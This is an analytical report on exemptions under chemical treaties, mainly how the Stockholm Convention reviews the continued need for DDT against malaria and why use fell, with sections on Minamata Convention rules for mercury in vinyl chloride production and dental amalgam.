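A party that opts out of the rules on a chemical counts as a country outside the convention for trade in that chemical, so exporters in other parties face stricter conditions when they supply that party.

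### Mercury in vinyl chloride production

Some manufacturers use a mercury catalyst to produce vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic. Under the Minamata Convention, parties must stop this use of mercury five years after the COP has established that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. The use can continue until then, so it has no fixed phase-out date.

The Minamata Convention did set an interim target of halving, between 2010 and 2020, the mercury used per tonne of vinyl chloride. A country that halved its rate but doubled its production would have used as much mercury as before.

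At COP-6 in November 2025, the EU, Norway and the United States proposed that the COP declare mercury-free catalysts feasible. The African Group, the United Kingdom, Iran and several other parties supported the proposal. China said the catalysts' feasibility was still highly uncertain, and both China and India asked for more discussion.

A working group discussed the proposal all week. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one party refused to accept the evidence and asked instead for a report on the criteria for judging feasibility. Others objected that the treaty did not call for such a report and that producing one could set a dangerous precedent. The COP recorded that it had not reached consensus and postponed the question to COP-7.

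Each postponement of the finding also postpones the ban. A finding in November 2025 would have led to a ban in November 2030. If COP-7 makes the finding in September 2027, the ban will start in September 2032.

Waiting for a finding avoids a ban that factories can't comply with, and the series of exemptions and extensions that might follow. The COP has shown that it can reach such findings. In 2023, it agreed that mercury-free alternatives were feasible for making sodium and potassium methylate and ethylate, another group of industrial chemicals.

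A country with a large industry to protect can dispute the evidence for as long as it likes. The treaty does not define "technically and economically feasible", so the country can always argue that a catalyst is still too expensive or hasn't yet worked on a large enough scale. Because the COP needs consensus, a single party can keep the use legal for everyone by objecting.

The supporters could also propose an amendment that gives vinyl chloride production a fixed phase-out date. A single objector could not block it, because the Minamata Convention allows a three-fourths majority to adopt amendments as a last resort. But the parties that rely on the mercury process could then opt out of the amendment.

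### The dentist's exception for mercury fillings

COP-6 also attached an exception to its 2034 phase-out of dental amalgam. After that date, parties may not allow the manufacture, import or export of amalgam, except where a dentist considers it necessary because of the patient's needs.

The African Group had proposed 2030, and all but two parties supported that date. One of the two wanted 2034 and the other wanted no date. Parties settled on 2034 after the party that wanted no date dropped its demand and the other refused to change its position. India said the alternatives were expensive and their quality was poorly controlled, while the United Kingdom, Iran and Singapore were concerned about the cost to their national dental services.

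The exception has no end date, and a government does not have to register for it or justify it to the COP. This makes sense for individual treatment because a dentist can examine the patient and judge whether another material would work, which a meeting of 150 governments can't do.

However, the exception could become routine. If amalgam is cheaper and quicker to use, dentists may judge it necessary more often than the COP intended. The exception refers to the patient's needs rather than the cost of treatment, but a patient who can't afford the alternative arguably needs amalgam too. Dentists' mercury use after 2034 will probably depend on national rules, such as whether they must record a medical reason for each filling.

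### How the routes compare

| Route | Who decides | Evidence required | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long date set at listing | The COP | None fixed; the POPRC advises, but the COP can add uses it did not recommend | The use ends on the date, or when the owner retires the equipment |
| Acceptable purpose for PFOS | The COP creates it, and a party joins by notification | A progress report every four years | The use continues |
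| New exemption after listing | The COP | None fixed in advance; annual reports afterwards for UV-328 | The ban stays in place; once granted, the UV-328 exemption ends in 2030 |
| Opting out | The party alone | None | The listing binds a party that stays silent for a year; after an opt-out, the use can continue |
| Mercury in vinyl chloride production | The COP, by consensus | Proof that alternatives are feasible, with no agreed criteria | The use continues |
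| Dentist's exception for amalgam | The dentist | A judgement about the patient's needs | The use continues |

The amount of evidence a party has to provide has little to do with how long it can continue the use. Korea had to justify its need for foam, answer questions and wait for a review, and received four years. Parties that want to repair military equipment with MCCPs can register without proving a need, and may be able to continue beyond 2041. A party that opts out provides no evidence and has no end date.

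The routes also put the burden of proof on different sides. An applicant for an extension has to explain why it still needs the chemical. For vinyl chloride, the parties that want a ban have to convince the others that the alternatives work. Uncertainty therefore weakens the case for an extension but helps the vinyl chloride use continue.

A fixed final date limits the damage from a poor decision. The COP granted the UV-328 exemption after the industry gave the POPRC wrong information, but the exemption ends in 2030 unless parties amend the treaty again. The exemptions for decaBDE in aircraft spare parts and for MCCPs in repair coatings have no fixed final date, and their length depends on how long airlines and armed forces choose to keep their old equipment.

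## How the continued need for DDT is reviewed

The Stockholm Convention sets no end date for DDT use, but its Conference of the Parties (COP) regularly reviews the need for it. At each of its twelve meetings from 2005 to 2025, the COP evaluated whether countries still needed the insecticide against malaria and other insect-borne diseases. Over that period, the need it recognized narrowed from DDT users in general to "a few specific settings". None of its conclusions ended or renewed a country's permission to use DDT.

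### Who may produce or use DDT

Part II of Annex B to the Stockholm Convention ends the production and use of DDT except by parties that have told the secretariat they intend to produce or use it. These parties appear in a public DDT register, separate from the register of specific exemptions. A registered party may use DDT only to control disease vectors, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and only when it has no locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives. It must also follow the recommendations and guidelines of the World Health Organization (WHO).

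Each government judges for itself whether it needs DDT. A party that "determines that it requires DDT" notifies the secretariat and WHO, neither of which can refuse, and the secretariat must add the party to the register "forthwith". Quick access makes sense in a health emergency, because a malaria outbreak could be over before the next COP. But nobody checks the government's reasoning in advance, and affordability is hard to contest from outside because it depends on the country's own health budget. Parties can still join the register, as Zimbabwe did in 2018 and the Federated States of Micronesia did in 2020.

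The link to WHO constrains DDT use somewhat. WHO regards DDT as a last resort, which a government should choose only after analysing every other option, according to *DDT*, a 2025 article in *The Lancet Planetary Health* by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues. Annex B does not specify an edition of WHO's guidelines, so WHO can presumably tighten the conditions by revising the guidelines. If WHO stopped recommending DDT altogether, spraying it would arguably breach the treaty even without an amendment by the COP.

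Every three years, a party that uses DDT must tell the secretariat and WHO how much it used, under what conditions, and how DDT fits into its strategy against disease. The COP also evaluates every three years whether DDT is still needed, consulting WHO and considering production and use, the available alternatives, and countries' progress towards being able to switch safely.

Paragraph 6 of Part II requires the evaluation but attaches no consequence to its result. Permissions to use DDT do not expire, so a finding that countries still need it does not renew them. If the COP found that the need had ended, or could not agree, registered parties would keep their permission until the COP amended Annex B.

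A finding that DDT is no longer needed could still have some legal effect. It would be evidence that alternatives were available, so a party that kept spraying DDT would find it harder to argue that it met the conditions in Annex B. A party that has good alternatives of its own cannot rely on a general finding that DDT is still needed.

A party can leave the register at any time by writing to the secretariat. It can rejoin by submitting a new notification, so leaving is much less risky than giving up a specific exemption.

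### How governments agreed to reviews without a deadline

Governments settled the DDT provision in the negotiations that ended in Johannesburg in December 2000. The conservation organisation WWF had campaigned for a worldwide end to DDT use by 2007. Supporters of a deadline argued that DDT persists in the environment and builds up in wildlife and breast milk, and that a fixed date would give donors and manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes.

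Malaria specialists opposed setting a date for ending DDT use, and hundreds of doctors and scientists signed an open letter against one, organised by the Malaria Foundation International. They argued mainly that people in poor countries would die if governments lost a cheap, long-lasting insecticide before they had a replacement they could afford. Many of the countries pressing for a ban no longer had malaria, so their own people would not face that risk.

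The final text was a compromise. Its goal is "reducing and ultimately eliminating" DDT, and the COP is to encourage national action plans and research on alternatives. The register and the reports show what use remains. Part II sets no end date, which met the specialists' central demand, but environmental groups got a regular occasion to argue for one.

Van den Berg and colleagues found that recorded worldwide use of DDT peaked in 2008, which gives some support to the specialists' caution about 2007. The peak does not prove that countries needed all the DDT they used, or that a deadline would have failed to produce substitutes sooner.

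### The expert group and its evidence

The COP takes its advice from the DDT expert group, which dates from 2005 and meets every two years. The Stockholm Convention's *Evaluation* describes a review in four steps. For the evaluation due at COP-13, they are:

1. **Questionnaire.** Parties report on their production and use of DDT in 2024 and 2025. The deadline was 30 June 2026.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** The secretariat compiles the answers and asks WHO and others for further information.
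3. **Expert assessment.** The expert group meets at least six months before the COP and makes recommendations. The secretariat scheduled this meeting for 14 to 16 September 2026.
4. **Decision.** The COP reaches its conclusion on the continued need for DDT. COP-13 opens on 19 April 2027.

The questionnaire covers production and use, alternatives, safety for people and the environment, and countries' capacity to control disease vectors, according to the Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires*. The COP revised it in 2007 and again in 2025. It collects two years of data to match the interval between COP meetings, although the treaty requires a report only every three years. The secretariat also expects producers to answer. Their answers have become more important because India, the sole remaining producer, now makes DDT only for export, and the treaty's paragraph on DDT reports mentions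 only parties that use it.

The secretariat does not appear to publish a response rate, but there are signs that reporting is incomplete. According to InforMEA, the COP made better reporting a priority for assistance in 2017. In 2019, in decision SC-9/2, it urged parties, "in particular" those on the DDT register, to answer the questionnaire. The treaty's process yielded so few data on DDT use from 2004 to 2008 that van den Berg and colleagues relied on figures WHO had collected separately.

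The register does not always match the questionnaires, so it is a poor guide to which countries use DDT. The Gambia reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 but never registered this use. Thirteen countries remained on the register in 2025, but only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe had used DDT in 2023.

Governments choose the experts, and at each round of appointments the COP names the parties that may nominate one. In 2019 it named nine parties from across the UN's five regions and left a tenth place open. Three of the nine, Botswana, Uganda and Yemen, were on the DDT register at the time.

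Eight members of the group co-wrote the *Lancet Planetary Health* article. They include specialists from Namibia, South Africa and Zambia and an official from the Indian health ministry's national centre for controlling insect-borne diseases. Their practical knowledge is valuable because whether an alternative works depends on local mosquitoes, houses and budgets. But some members who advise on the need for DDT work for, or were nominated by, governments that want to keep access to it. The article gives little sign that this has made the group defend DDT, since it describes a global phase-out as within reach and recommends more help for the last users.

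### How the conclusions narrowed

The Stockholm Convention's *COP Decisions on DDT* contains extracts from all twelve decisions. For seven of the meetings, the table gives the COP's conclusion on the continued need for DDT, and for the other five it gives another part of the decision.

| Meeting | What the COP concluded or did |
|---|---|
| COP-1, 2005 | Countries currently using DDT may need to continue until locally appropriate and cost-effective alternatives are available |
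| COP-2, 2006 | Noted a WHO study on how to collect better information |
| COP-3, 2007 | Adopted a revised process for reporting and evaluation |
| COP-4, 2009 | Repeated the 2005 conclusion |
| COP-5, 2011 | Countries "relying on" DDT may need to continue until such alternatives are available |
| COP-6, 2013 | Noted the expert group's report and its conclusions |
| COP-7, 2015 | Countries relying on indoor residual spraying may need DDT in specific settings that still lack locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives |
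| COP-8, 2017 | Repeated the 2015 conclusion in almost the same words |
| COP-9, 2019 | Repeated it again |
| COP-10, 2022 | Began consultations with registered parties on a possible phase-out plan |
| COP-11, 2023 | Noted a report on the first consultations, with 18 parties |
| COP-12, 2025 | The need for DDT against malaria is "justified only in a few specific settings" |

The COP made its biggest change in wording in 2015. It had previously referred to whole countries that used or relied on DDT, but now referred to particular settings and to one method, indoor residual spraying, in which workers coat the walls and ceilings of homes with insecticide to kill the insects that rest there. The test for alternatives also changed from "cost-effective" to safe, effective and affordable. This second change was smaller than it looks, because Annex B had contained the new test since 2001.

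At a meeting in December 2012, the experts had already recognized a need for DDT in specific settings where safer or effective alternatives were lacking, according to IISD (2013), which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But the trend was not entirely steady. Belarus's Ministry of Natural Resources (2022) reported that the group concluded at its meeting that November that countries relying on DDT may need to continue using it, much as the COP had concluded in 2011.

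The 2025 conclusion is narrower again, but its exact scope is unclear. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports it as a finding about malaria, while the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* describes it as covering disease vectors generally, in "very specific settings". The difference has little practical effect now, because malaria is the only disease countries still use DDT against. It could matter if a government wanted to spray against another disease in an emergency.

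The COP has not said which settings it means. According to van den Berg and colleagues, the expert group's advice considers the cost and availability of alternatives, the management of insecticide resistance, and the need to respond to outbreaks when alternatives are unavailable. A country that does not currently use DDT could still have the last of these needs. Each government can therefore decide that the finding applies to it, as it already does with the conditions in Annex B.

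### The dispute over a timeline in 2011

The most serious attempt to add a deadline came at COP-5 in April 2011. The details come from a partisan source, Africa Fighting Malaria's *AFM Observations on the 5th Conference of Parties of the Stockholm Convention* (2023). The group campaigned for the use of DDT against malaria and harshly criticized the governments that wanted a deadline.

By its account, the secretariat had already suggested ending DDT use by 2020, and Switzerland proposed the same deadline during the debate. On the final day, the European Union circulated a text under which COP-6 would set a timeline for elimination. WHO opposed any timeline, and the African group and India refused to accept one. The COP needed consensus, so it adopted its decision without a date, but it asked the expert group for an in-depth assessment of the continued need for DDT.

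The treaty sets no date for eliminating DDT, but it states a goal of eventual elimination, and the parties could add a date by amendment. Africa Fighting Malaria therefore overstated its case when it argued that the treaty excluded a timeline and called the secretariat's plan for 2020 illegal. The group had a stronger case for eliminating malaria before eliminating a tool against it. It offered no evidence for its claim that lobbying by the insecticide industry or by anti-insecticide campaigners led to the EU's proposal.

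The group noted that only one manufacturer remained and that supplies were uncertain. A timeline in an ordinary COP decision could not have removed anyone's legal right to use DDT, but it might have persuaded that manufacturer to close early, which could have left countries without DDT. It might also have encouraged companies and donors to invest in replacements, which was the argument made in 2000 for a deadline.

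### COP-12 and the evaluation due in 2027

The debate in April 2025 was much shorter. Many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still needed DDT in their work against malaria because they lacked alternatives, and that they could not phase it out by 2025. Part II of Annex B sets no 2025 deadline, so unlike Korea, they were not asking the COP for more time. The COP adopted its decision the same day.

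The African countries' statement and the COP's narrower finding are compatible, because a government can need DDT as a reserve without spraying it every year. Eswatini and Uganda, for example, have stayed on the register for emergencies. Three countries were using DDT in 2023, but more wanted to keep the option, so the number that "need" it depends on whether the word covers reserve use.

COP-12 encouraged users to adopt other insecticides for indoor spraying and to use newer kinds of treated bed nets. It asked the UN Environment Programme to keep leading a road map for developing alternatives. It also decided to evaluate the need for DDT again at COP-13 and to continue the consultations on phase-out plans if there was enough money.

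The fourth round of consultations took place in Geneva from 5 to 7 May 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *4th meeting of the Intersessional Process of consultations on DDT (IP4)*. The EU, which had wanted a timeline in 2011, paid for the meeting. The meeting was meant to help registered parties with possible phase-out plans and let them share what they had learned.

The expert group's agenda for September 2026 included the results of these consultations, the state of DDT production and use, and countries' capacity to switch from DDT. The group's recommendations will go to COP-13. The Stockholm Convention secretariat published the group's report for COP-12 in late February 2025, about two months before the meeting. On the same schedule, governments would receive the new report around February 2027.

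### What the reviews changed

The clearest result of the reviews is a continuous series of figures on DDT use since 2009, which the register could not have provided. The figures cannot rule out unreported use, and van den Berg and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of illegal trade. Still, the COP can now see that very few countries spray DDT, and its recent conclusions reflect this.

The COP has also given guidance in its decisions. In 2017 it urged parties to consult WHO before considering DDT against the insects that spread arboviruses such as dengue and Zika. In 2019 it encouraged DDT users to monitor the exposure of spray workers and of people living in sprayed homes. Neither decision required governments to report specifically on this advice, so it is hard to establish whether they followed it.

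The effect on funding is plausible but less certain. At its first meeting, the COP asked the treaty's financial mechanism to support work on alternatives to DDT and help countries build the capacity to control disease vectors. The Global Environment Facility, which finances work under the treaty, later supported trials in African countries and helped India's state-owned DDT manufacturer move into other products. Van den Berg and colleagues say this support "played a pivotal role" in phasing out DDT. They know the programmes well, but most of them belong to the group whose work they are assessing. The order of events fits their explanation, but the money might have come anyway.

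The COP did not begin pressing individual countries until 17 years after its first evaluation, when it started country consultations with online meetings in October 2022 and March 2023, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Intersessional Process of consultations with Parties in the DDT register*. Delegates from ten countries then met in Geneva in June 2024. The BRS Secretariat's *Collective Action against DDT*, a promotional account of the process, lists recommendations that include stronger political commitment, better coordination between ministries and easier access to affordable alternatives.

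Five countries have left the register since the consultations began, compared with three in all the years before. The timing suggests that the meetings prompted governments to withdraw. But none of the eight appears to have given up DDT in order to leave, since each withdrew at least six years after its last reported use. Mozambique, the most recent user among them, last sprayed DDT in 2015. Any of these countries could register again by sending a letter.

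The consultations may have done more for countries that still used DDT, since they identified what each one needed to switch. Van den Berg and colleagues think the phase-out could have gone faster if such targeted support had started earlier, though this is a judgement rather than a measured effect. They also describe insects' resistance to DDT as a major reason why countries changed to other insecticides, and that would have happened without any review.

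The reviews can also help a government defend its spraying of DDT. A South African parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly cited the expert group's eighth meeting, which reaffirmed a need for DDT in specific settings. The reply stated that South Africa was one of those settings because a major malaria mosquito there had become highly resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides most often used instead.

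## Why DDT use persisted and then fell

Recorded use of DDT fell from 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023, mostly because India sprayed less of it. The best-documented cause is insecticide resistance, which led India and Ethiopia to switch chemicals. A few southern African countries kept DDT because the cheapest insecticides had stopped working there and newer ones cost more. The Stockholm Convention sets no end date for this use, so countries could continue, but that does not explain why some stopped a decade or more before others.

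### Production and use since 2001

The figures below are in tonnes of active ingredient. The averages come from van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen's *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (2017), and the single-year figures from the 2025 *Lancet Planetary Health* article by van den Berg and colleagues.

| Period | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007, yearly average | 5,144 (2003–2007 only) | 5,388 |
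| 2008 | No single figure | 6,170 |
| 2009 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 3,441 |
| 2008–2014, yearly average | 3,491 | 3,772 |
| 2023 | 309 | 369 |

Global DDT use did not clearly decline in the treaty's first years. India cut its use from 4,893 tonnes in 2001 to 3,415 in 2009, but African countries used more as international funders paid for large spraying campaigns. Production held steady between 2009 and 2015 and then dropped every year.

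The sudden fall in DDT use between 2008 and 2009 may be partly an artefact, because it comes exactly where the 2025 article switches from WHO data to the DDT expert group's reports. Ethiopia used 1,445 tonnes in 2008 and then switched to other insecticides, which could explain about half of the drop. India does not explain the rest, because the 2017 paper shows its use rising that year. World use still fell by 89% from 2009 to 2023.

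Gaps in reporting affect the list of countries using DDT more than the total amount used. Thirty parties answered the questionnaire for 2012 to 2014, and only India, Mozambique and South Africa reported using DDT. Independent publications showed that Botswana, the Gambia, Namibia, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Zimbabwe were using it too. Van den Berg and colleagues (2017) estimated that these five countries together used about 150 tonnes a year, or 4% of average annual world use.

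The lack of figures for North Korea after 2006 is a more serious gap. The country used between 160 and 190 tonnes of DDT a year in the early 2000s, almost all of it in farming and forestry, which the Stockholm Convention does not allow.

Production is a poor measure of DDT use, because countries also spray from old stocks. Between 2003 and 2014, they used 9% more DDT than manufacturers made.

### Why spraying programmes valued DDT

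Indoor residual spraying limits malaria even though a mosquito may have bitten someone before it rests on a sprayed wall. The parasite needs more than a week inside the mosquito before it can infect the next person, and few mosquitoes live that long if crews spray most houses in a village.

The method works best against species that stay indoors. South Africa eliminated one of them, *Anopheles funestus*, with DDT in the 1950s and recorded it only once in the next 50 years, according to *Pyrethroid resistance in southern African Anopheles funestus extends to Likoma Island*.

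DDT stays active on a wall for a long time, so a single round of spraying can cover a long malaria season. If an insecticide wears off mid-season, the programme has to pay again for crews, vehicles and supervision as well as for more insecticide. In US-funded programmes in 13 African countries, spraying cost an average of $7.69 per person protected per year, and the insecticide made up only about a quarter of that.

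DDT is the cheaper choice only where pyrethroids no longer work. According to the 2025 article, the newest insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT, and using them instead would make the whole operation 16% to 24% more expensive per person. But they cost 4.8 to 8.7 times as much as pyrethroids, so DDT costs about twice as much as a pyrethroid.

Tonnage also exaggerates how much of the world's spraying relied on DDT. Crews in South Africa applied 2 grams of DDT per square metre of wall, but only 0.02 grams of the pyrethroid deltamethrin. A country that switches from one to the other changes the weight of insecticide it uses by a factor of 100, even if it sprays the same houses.

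### South Africa's switch and return

In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in the north of KwaZulu-Natal, a province that borders Mozambique. *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* (Duffy and Mutabingwa, 2005) reports that malaria cases in the province rose from about 600 in 1991–92 to more than 30,000 in 1999–2000. *High levels of imported asymptomatic malaria but limited local transmission in KwaZulu-Natal* reports more than 40,000 cases and over 300 deaths in 2000 alone.

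In 1999 researchers found that *Anopheles funestus* had returned and was resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides the province had been spraying for three years. Carbamates, another class of insecticide, were a poor alternative because the mosquitoes were resistant to them too.

The standard malaria drug was failing at the same time. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) reports that by 2000 the drug cured only 11% of patients. It had worked until 1996, according to *Assessment of the therapeutic efficacy of artemether-lumefantrine*, so it began to fail the year the province gave up DDT. Patients who are not cured can go on infecting mosquitoes, which would have worsened the epidemic whatever the province sprayed.

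Floods are another explanation for the rise in malaria in the neighbouring province of Mpumalanga, but they can account for only the last part of it. Cases there had already risen from 1,206 in 1987 to 11,171 in 1999, according to *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa*. The province had 13,856 cases in 2000.

Three changes followed within a year:

- **March 2000:** KwaZulu-Natal resumed spraying DDT in traditional houses of mud, reed or wood. It kept using pyrethroids in Western-style houses, because DDT leaves an unsightly residue on paint and plaster.
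- **October 2000:** Spraying began across the border in southern Mozambique.
- **January 2001:** Clinics introduced a new drug combination, artemether-lumefantrine, which cured 97 of 98 patients in a later trial.

At the four clinics and hospitals that Barnes and colleagues studied, malaria deaths fell by 89% in the first year after these changes. By 2003 outpatient cases were down by 99% and deaths by 97%.

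It is hard to establish how much DDT contributed to this recovery. The province had ten months with DDT and without the new drug, but malaria there peaks between January and May, so most of those months were in the low season. The best evidence for DDT is that by 2003 researchers found the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* at only three sites in northern KwaZulu-Natal, which a better drug can't explain. The spraying in Mozambique may have helped by reducing the number of mosquitoes that crossed the border.

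The epidemic is strong evidence that pyrethroids had failed in this area and that South Africa needed a different insecticide quickly, but weaker evidence that giving up DDT was dangerous elsewhere, because the outcome depended on which insecticides the local mosquitoes could survive. The epidemic peaked while governments were negotiating the Stockholm Convention, and according to the 2017 paper it contributed to their decision to keep DDT available against disease. Several neighbouring countries had similar problems with pyrethroids and also later went back to DDT.

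### India as producer and main user

India used 84% of the world's DDT between 2001 and 2014, so the global figures mostly reflect Indian policy. The Indian government also owned the factories. It set up the company now called HIL (India) Limited in 1954 to supply DDT to the national malaria programme, according to the Indian Department of Chemicals & Petrochemicals' *Annual Report 2025-26*. China was the main supplier to Africa until it ended production in 2008 and exports in 2010. HIL then became the only known manufacturer.

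India sprayed DDT against malaria and visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection that sandflies spread. Spraying against leishmaniasis accounted for 19% of the world's DDT use in the 2000s and an estimated 42% in 2014, as India moved DDT away from malaria control, possibly because its malaria mosquitoes were becoming less susceptible. The sandflies then developed resistance too, and in 2016 India switched to a pyrethroid to control them.

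India has said that it stopped making DDT for its own use in mid-2024 and would stop spraying it from April 2025. As of December 2026, the global data series runs only to 2023, but the expert group's next report should show whether India kept to its plan.

Production for export is less clear. The Department of Chemicals & Petrochemicals records 280 tonnes of DDT in the year to March 2023, 10 tonnes the following year and none in the year to March 2025. The 2025 article gives 309 tonnes for calendar year 2023 alone, more than the department's combined total of 290 tonnes for the two overlapping years. The department's report also describes HIL as still supplying DDT, mainly to African countries. HIL may be exporting from stock, or the department's table, which relies on monthly returns from manufacturers, may be incomplete.

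Export quantities are small. In July 2020 HIL supplied South Africa with 20.6 tonnes of powder containing 75% DDT, according to IndBiz's *India helps South Africa in malaria control* (2020). HIL's listed capacity for DDT is 5,000 tonnes a year.

HIL no longer depends on DDT for its income. Its recorded DDT output was zero in the year to March 2025, yet its revenue was the highest in five years, although it made a loss. It has made insecticide-treated bed nets since 2020, with an initial capacity of 10 million a year. It also planned to open a plant by July 2026 to make a bacterial product that kills mosquito larvae.

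India has asked how long it should keep its DDT plant open for other countries, which may go on using DDT for as long as India supplies it. If HIL, the plant's operator, closed it, DDT use could end once stocks ran out, sooner than any COP decision would end it. That would be risky for a country that had not yet paid for a replacement.

### Health risks and malaria deaths

The people most exposed to DDT are spray workers and the families whose homes they spray. In some areas, WHO found exposures above the level of potential concern, particularly for spray workers, unborn children and infants exposed through breast milk. The BRS Secretariat lists cancer and reproductive harm among the effects researchers have linked to DDT.

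This evidence justifies protecting workers and residents and looking for substitutes, but it does not show how many people indoor spraying makes ill. An exposure above a level of concern means harm is possible, and a link between DDT and a disease may partly reflect other differences between the people compared. Researchers also know far less about the health effects of the newest insecticides than about those of DDT, so they can't yet say how much safer a switch would be.

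The number of deaths that DDT prevents is just as uncertain. IVCC (2025), a partnership that develops mosquito-control products, estimates that bed nets and spraying together have prevented about 3.5 million malaria deaths since 2000. The estimate comes from a model and does not separate DDT from other insecticides. Nets probably account for most of the deaths prevented in recent years, because spraying protected only 1.6% of people at risk in 2023, down from 5.3% in 2010.

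KwaZulu-Natal gives a better idea of what can happen when mosquito control fails. About 600,000 people there lived in areas with malaria, and more than 300 of them died of it in 2000, roughly one in 2,000. Some of these deaths were due to the failing drug. But they happened within a few years, in a place where malaria had been rare, while any harm from DDT would probably take much longer to appear.

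Today the alternative to DDT is usually a more expensive insecticide rather than no spraying. If spraying costs 16% to 24% more per person and the budget stays the same, a programme can protect about 14% to 20% fewer people. Most of the danger in giving up DDT comes from this loss of coverage, which extra money could prevent. Van den Berg and colleagues note that nobody has done a full cost-benefit analysis of DDT against the alternatives, including indirect costs.

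### Why some countries kept using DDT

Medical need is well documented in southern Africa but explains little of the world's DDT use. South Africa never used more than 75 tonnes in a year between 2001 and 2014, while India used at least 3,000 tonnes every year. India needed an effective insecticide because very large populations were at risk from both diseases. But it is doubtful that India still needed DDT by the end of that period, when resistance was spreading among its mosquitoes and sandflies.

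Low cost can't fully explain DDT's continued use either, because pyrethroids are cheaper. Cost matters most where pyrethroids have failed. South Africa says it still needs DDT because effective alternatives are expensive and complicated to buy, although its own pilot studies of new insecticides have had promising results. It pays for spraying entirely from its national budget, and malaria competes with other health programmes for that money. In 2000 it needed DDT mainly because it had few insecticides that worked, but its reasons are now largely financial.

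There would still be some technical need for DDT even if the alternatives cost the same. South Africa and Zimbabwe use DDT alongside other insecticides to slow the development of resistance, which works better when there are more classes of insecticide to choose from. Zimbabwe used an average of 158 tonnes of DDT a year from 2018 to 2023, the most in Africa, and wants to make it a last option. *DDT for malaria control*, a 2026 conference abstract, lists malaria risk and cost among the reasons for continued use in the region.

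The evidence that DDT use persisted out of habit is circumstantial. India used between 3,000 and 3,415 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2014, despite the growing resistance. A health ministry that buys from a state-owned factory has an easy reason to repeat its order, but a programme that sprays the same districts every year would also use a steady amount.

The treaty set no end date for DDT use in any country, so the lack of one can't explain the differences between countries. Ethiopia stopped using DDT around 2009 and Mauritius in 2011, while Zimbabwe joined the DDT register in 2018. The lack of an end date did let countries continue without seeking an extension. Under the ordinary five-year limit, permission would have ended unless extended in May 2009, when the world was still using more than 3,000 tonnes a year. Nobody can tell how many countries, with the limit in place, would have stopped,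 obtained extensions or broken the treaty.

Other obstacles can matter more than the treaty, as they did in Uganda. In 2008 the country sprayed DDT in two districts for one season, until its High Court ordered a halt. The order was later lifted, but Uganda did not resume spraying.

### Why use fell

**Insecticide resistance** is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Ethiopia, once Africa's largest user of DDT, switched to deltamethrin after reports that its main malaria mosquito was resistant to DDT. India stopped using DDT against sandflies for the same reason. That use probably came to around 1,300 tonnes in 2014, so ending it would account for almost half of the fall in world use between 2014 and 2023. DDT use lasted longer in southern Africa because most malaria mosquitoes there have remained susceptible to it. When resistance emerged in Namibia in 2020, the country switched to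 other insecticides and reported no DDT use from 2021.

**New products** explain less of the fall in DDT use than their number suggests. The number of indoor spraying products that met WHO's standards rose from 15 in 2004 to 29 in 2024, and since 2017 these have included four new classes of insecticide. But Ethiopia and India replaced DDT with pyrethroids, which were already widely available, and India also relied more on pyrethroid-treated nets. The newer insecticides matter more for South Africa and Zimbabwe, which can't count on pyrethroids.

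**Donor policy** both raised and lowered DDT use. International funding for malaria control expanded spraying in Africa in the 2000s and increased DDT use there until 2009. Later, rising costs and stagnant budgets reduced spraying of every kind. Donors also helped HIL develop alternatives. But the world spent $4 billion on malaria control in 2023, less than half of what WHO's targets required, and US aid cuts in 2025 could make it harder for some countries to pay for replacements for DDT.

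**Falling malaria** is consistent with India's drop in DDT use, but the direction of cause is unclear. India's malaria cases and deaths both fell by nearly 80% between 2015 and 2025 (Bajeli-Datt, 2026, *Malaria cases, deaths have dipped by 80% between 2015 and 2025*). Cases fell from 255,500 in 2024 to 233,555 in 2025 (National Centre for Vector Borne Disease Control, 2026, *Epidemiological Report upto the month of December 2024-2025*). India's DDT use fell by at least 88% between 2014 and 2023. With fewer cases, India had fewer places to spray, but better nets and other insecticides may have reduced both malaria and the demand for DDT.

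South Africa faces the opposite trend, with malaria cases in Mpumalanga four times as high in January 2026 as a year earlier, according to Terra Daily's *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa*. Such an increase gives the government good reason to be cautious about changing insecticides, especially after the experience of 1996.

**Treaty review** probably had a smaller effect on total DDT use. The COP first evaluated the need for DDT in 2005, but use was still high three years later. The steep decline after 2015 followed the COP's narrower conclusion that year, but India's change of insecticide in 2016 is documented as a response to resistance. Botswana, Namibia and Zambia stopped using DDT before the later consultations began, so those meetings can't explain why they stopped.

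The treaty may have had more influence through national law. Of the 108 parties that reported on their laws by 2014, 82% prohibited DDT in agriculture and 68% prohibited it in public health. About half of the countries with such laws adopted or amended them after 2001, most often in the first few years. These bans make a return to DDT harder, but many of the countries were not using it against disease anyway.

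China's withdrawal from the market may also have contributed to the fall. African use dropped after 2009, just as China, the region's main supplier, stopped exporting DDT. India took over the trade, so DDT remained available, but buying it may have become slower or more expensive.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Indian district records would be the most useful evidence on why DDT use fell, because India accounts for most of the decline and its districts shared the same treaty rules and the same state-owned supplier, HIL. If spraying stopped first where tests had found resistant insects, that would support resistance as the main cause. If it stopped first where malaria had already become rare, falling malaria would be the better explanation. If it stopped everywhere at once, that would point to a national decision, perhaps connected with donor support for HIL.

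A subsidy could help test whether cost or technical need keeps DDT in use in southern Africa. A donor could pay the extra cost of a new insecticide in some districts of South Africa or Zimbabwe and leave the others with their existing budgets. If the subsidised districts gave up DDT and kept malaria under control, price was the main obstacle to replacing it. If they still wanted DDT in their rotation, officials would have to show from resistance tests that the other insecticides were not enough. Without that evidence, habit would become a more likely explanation.

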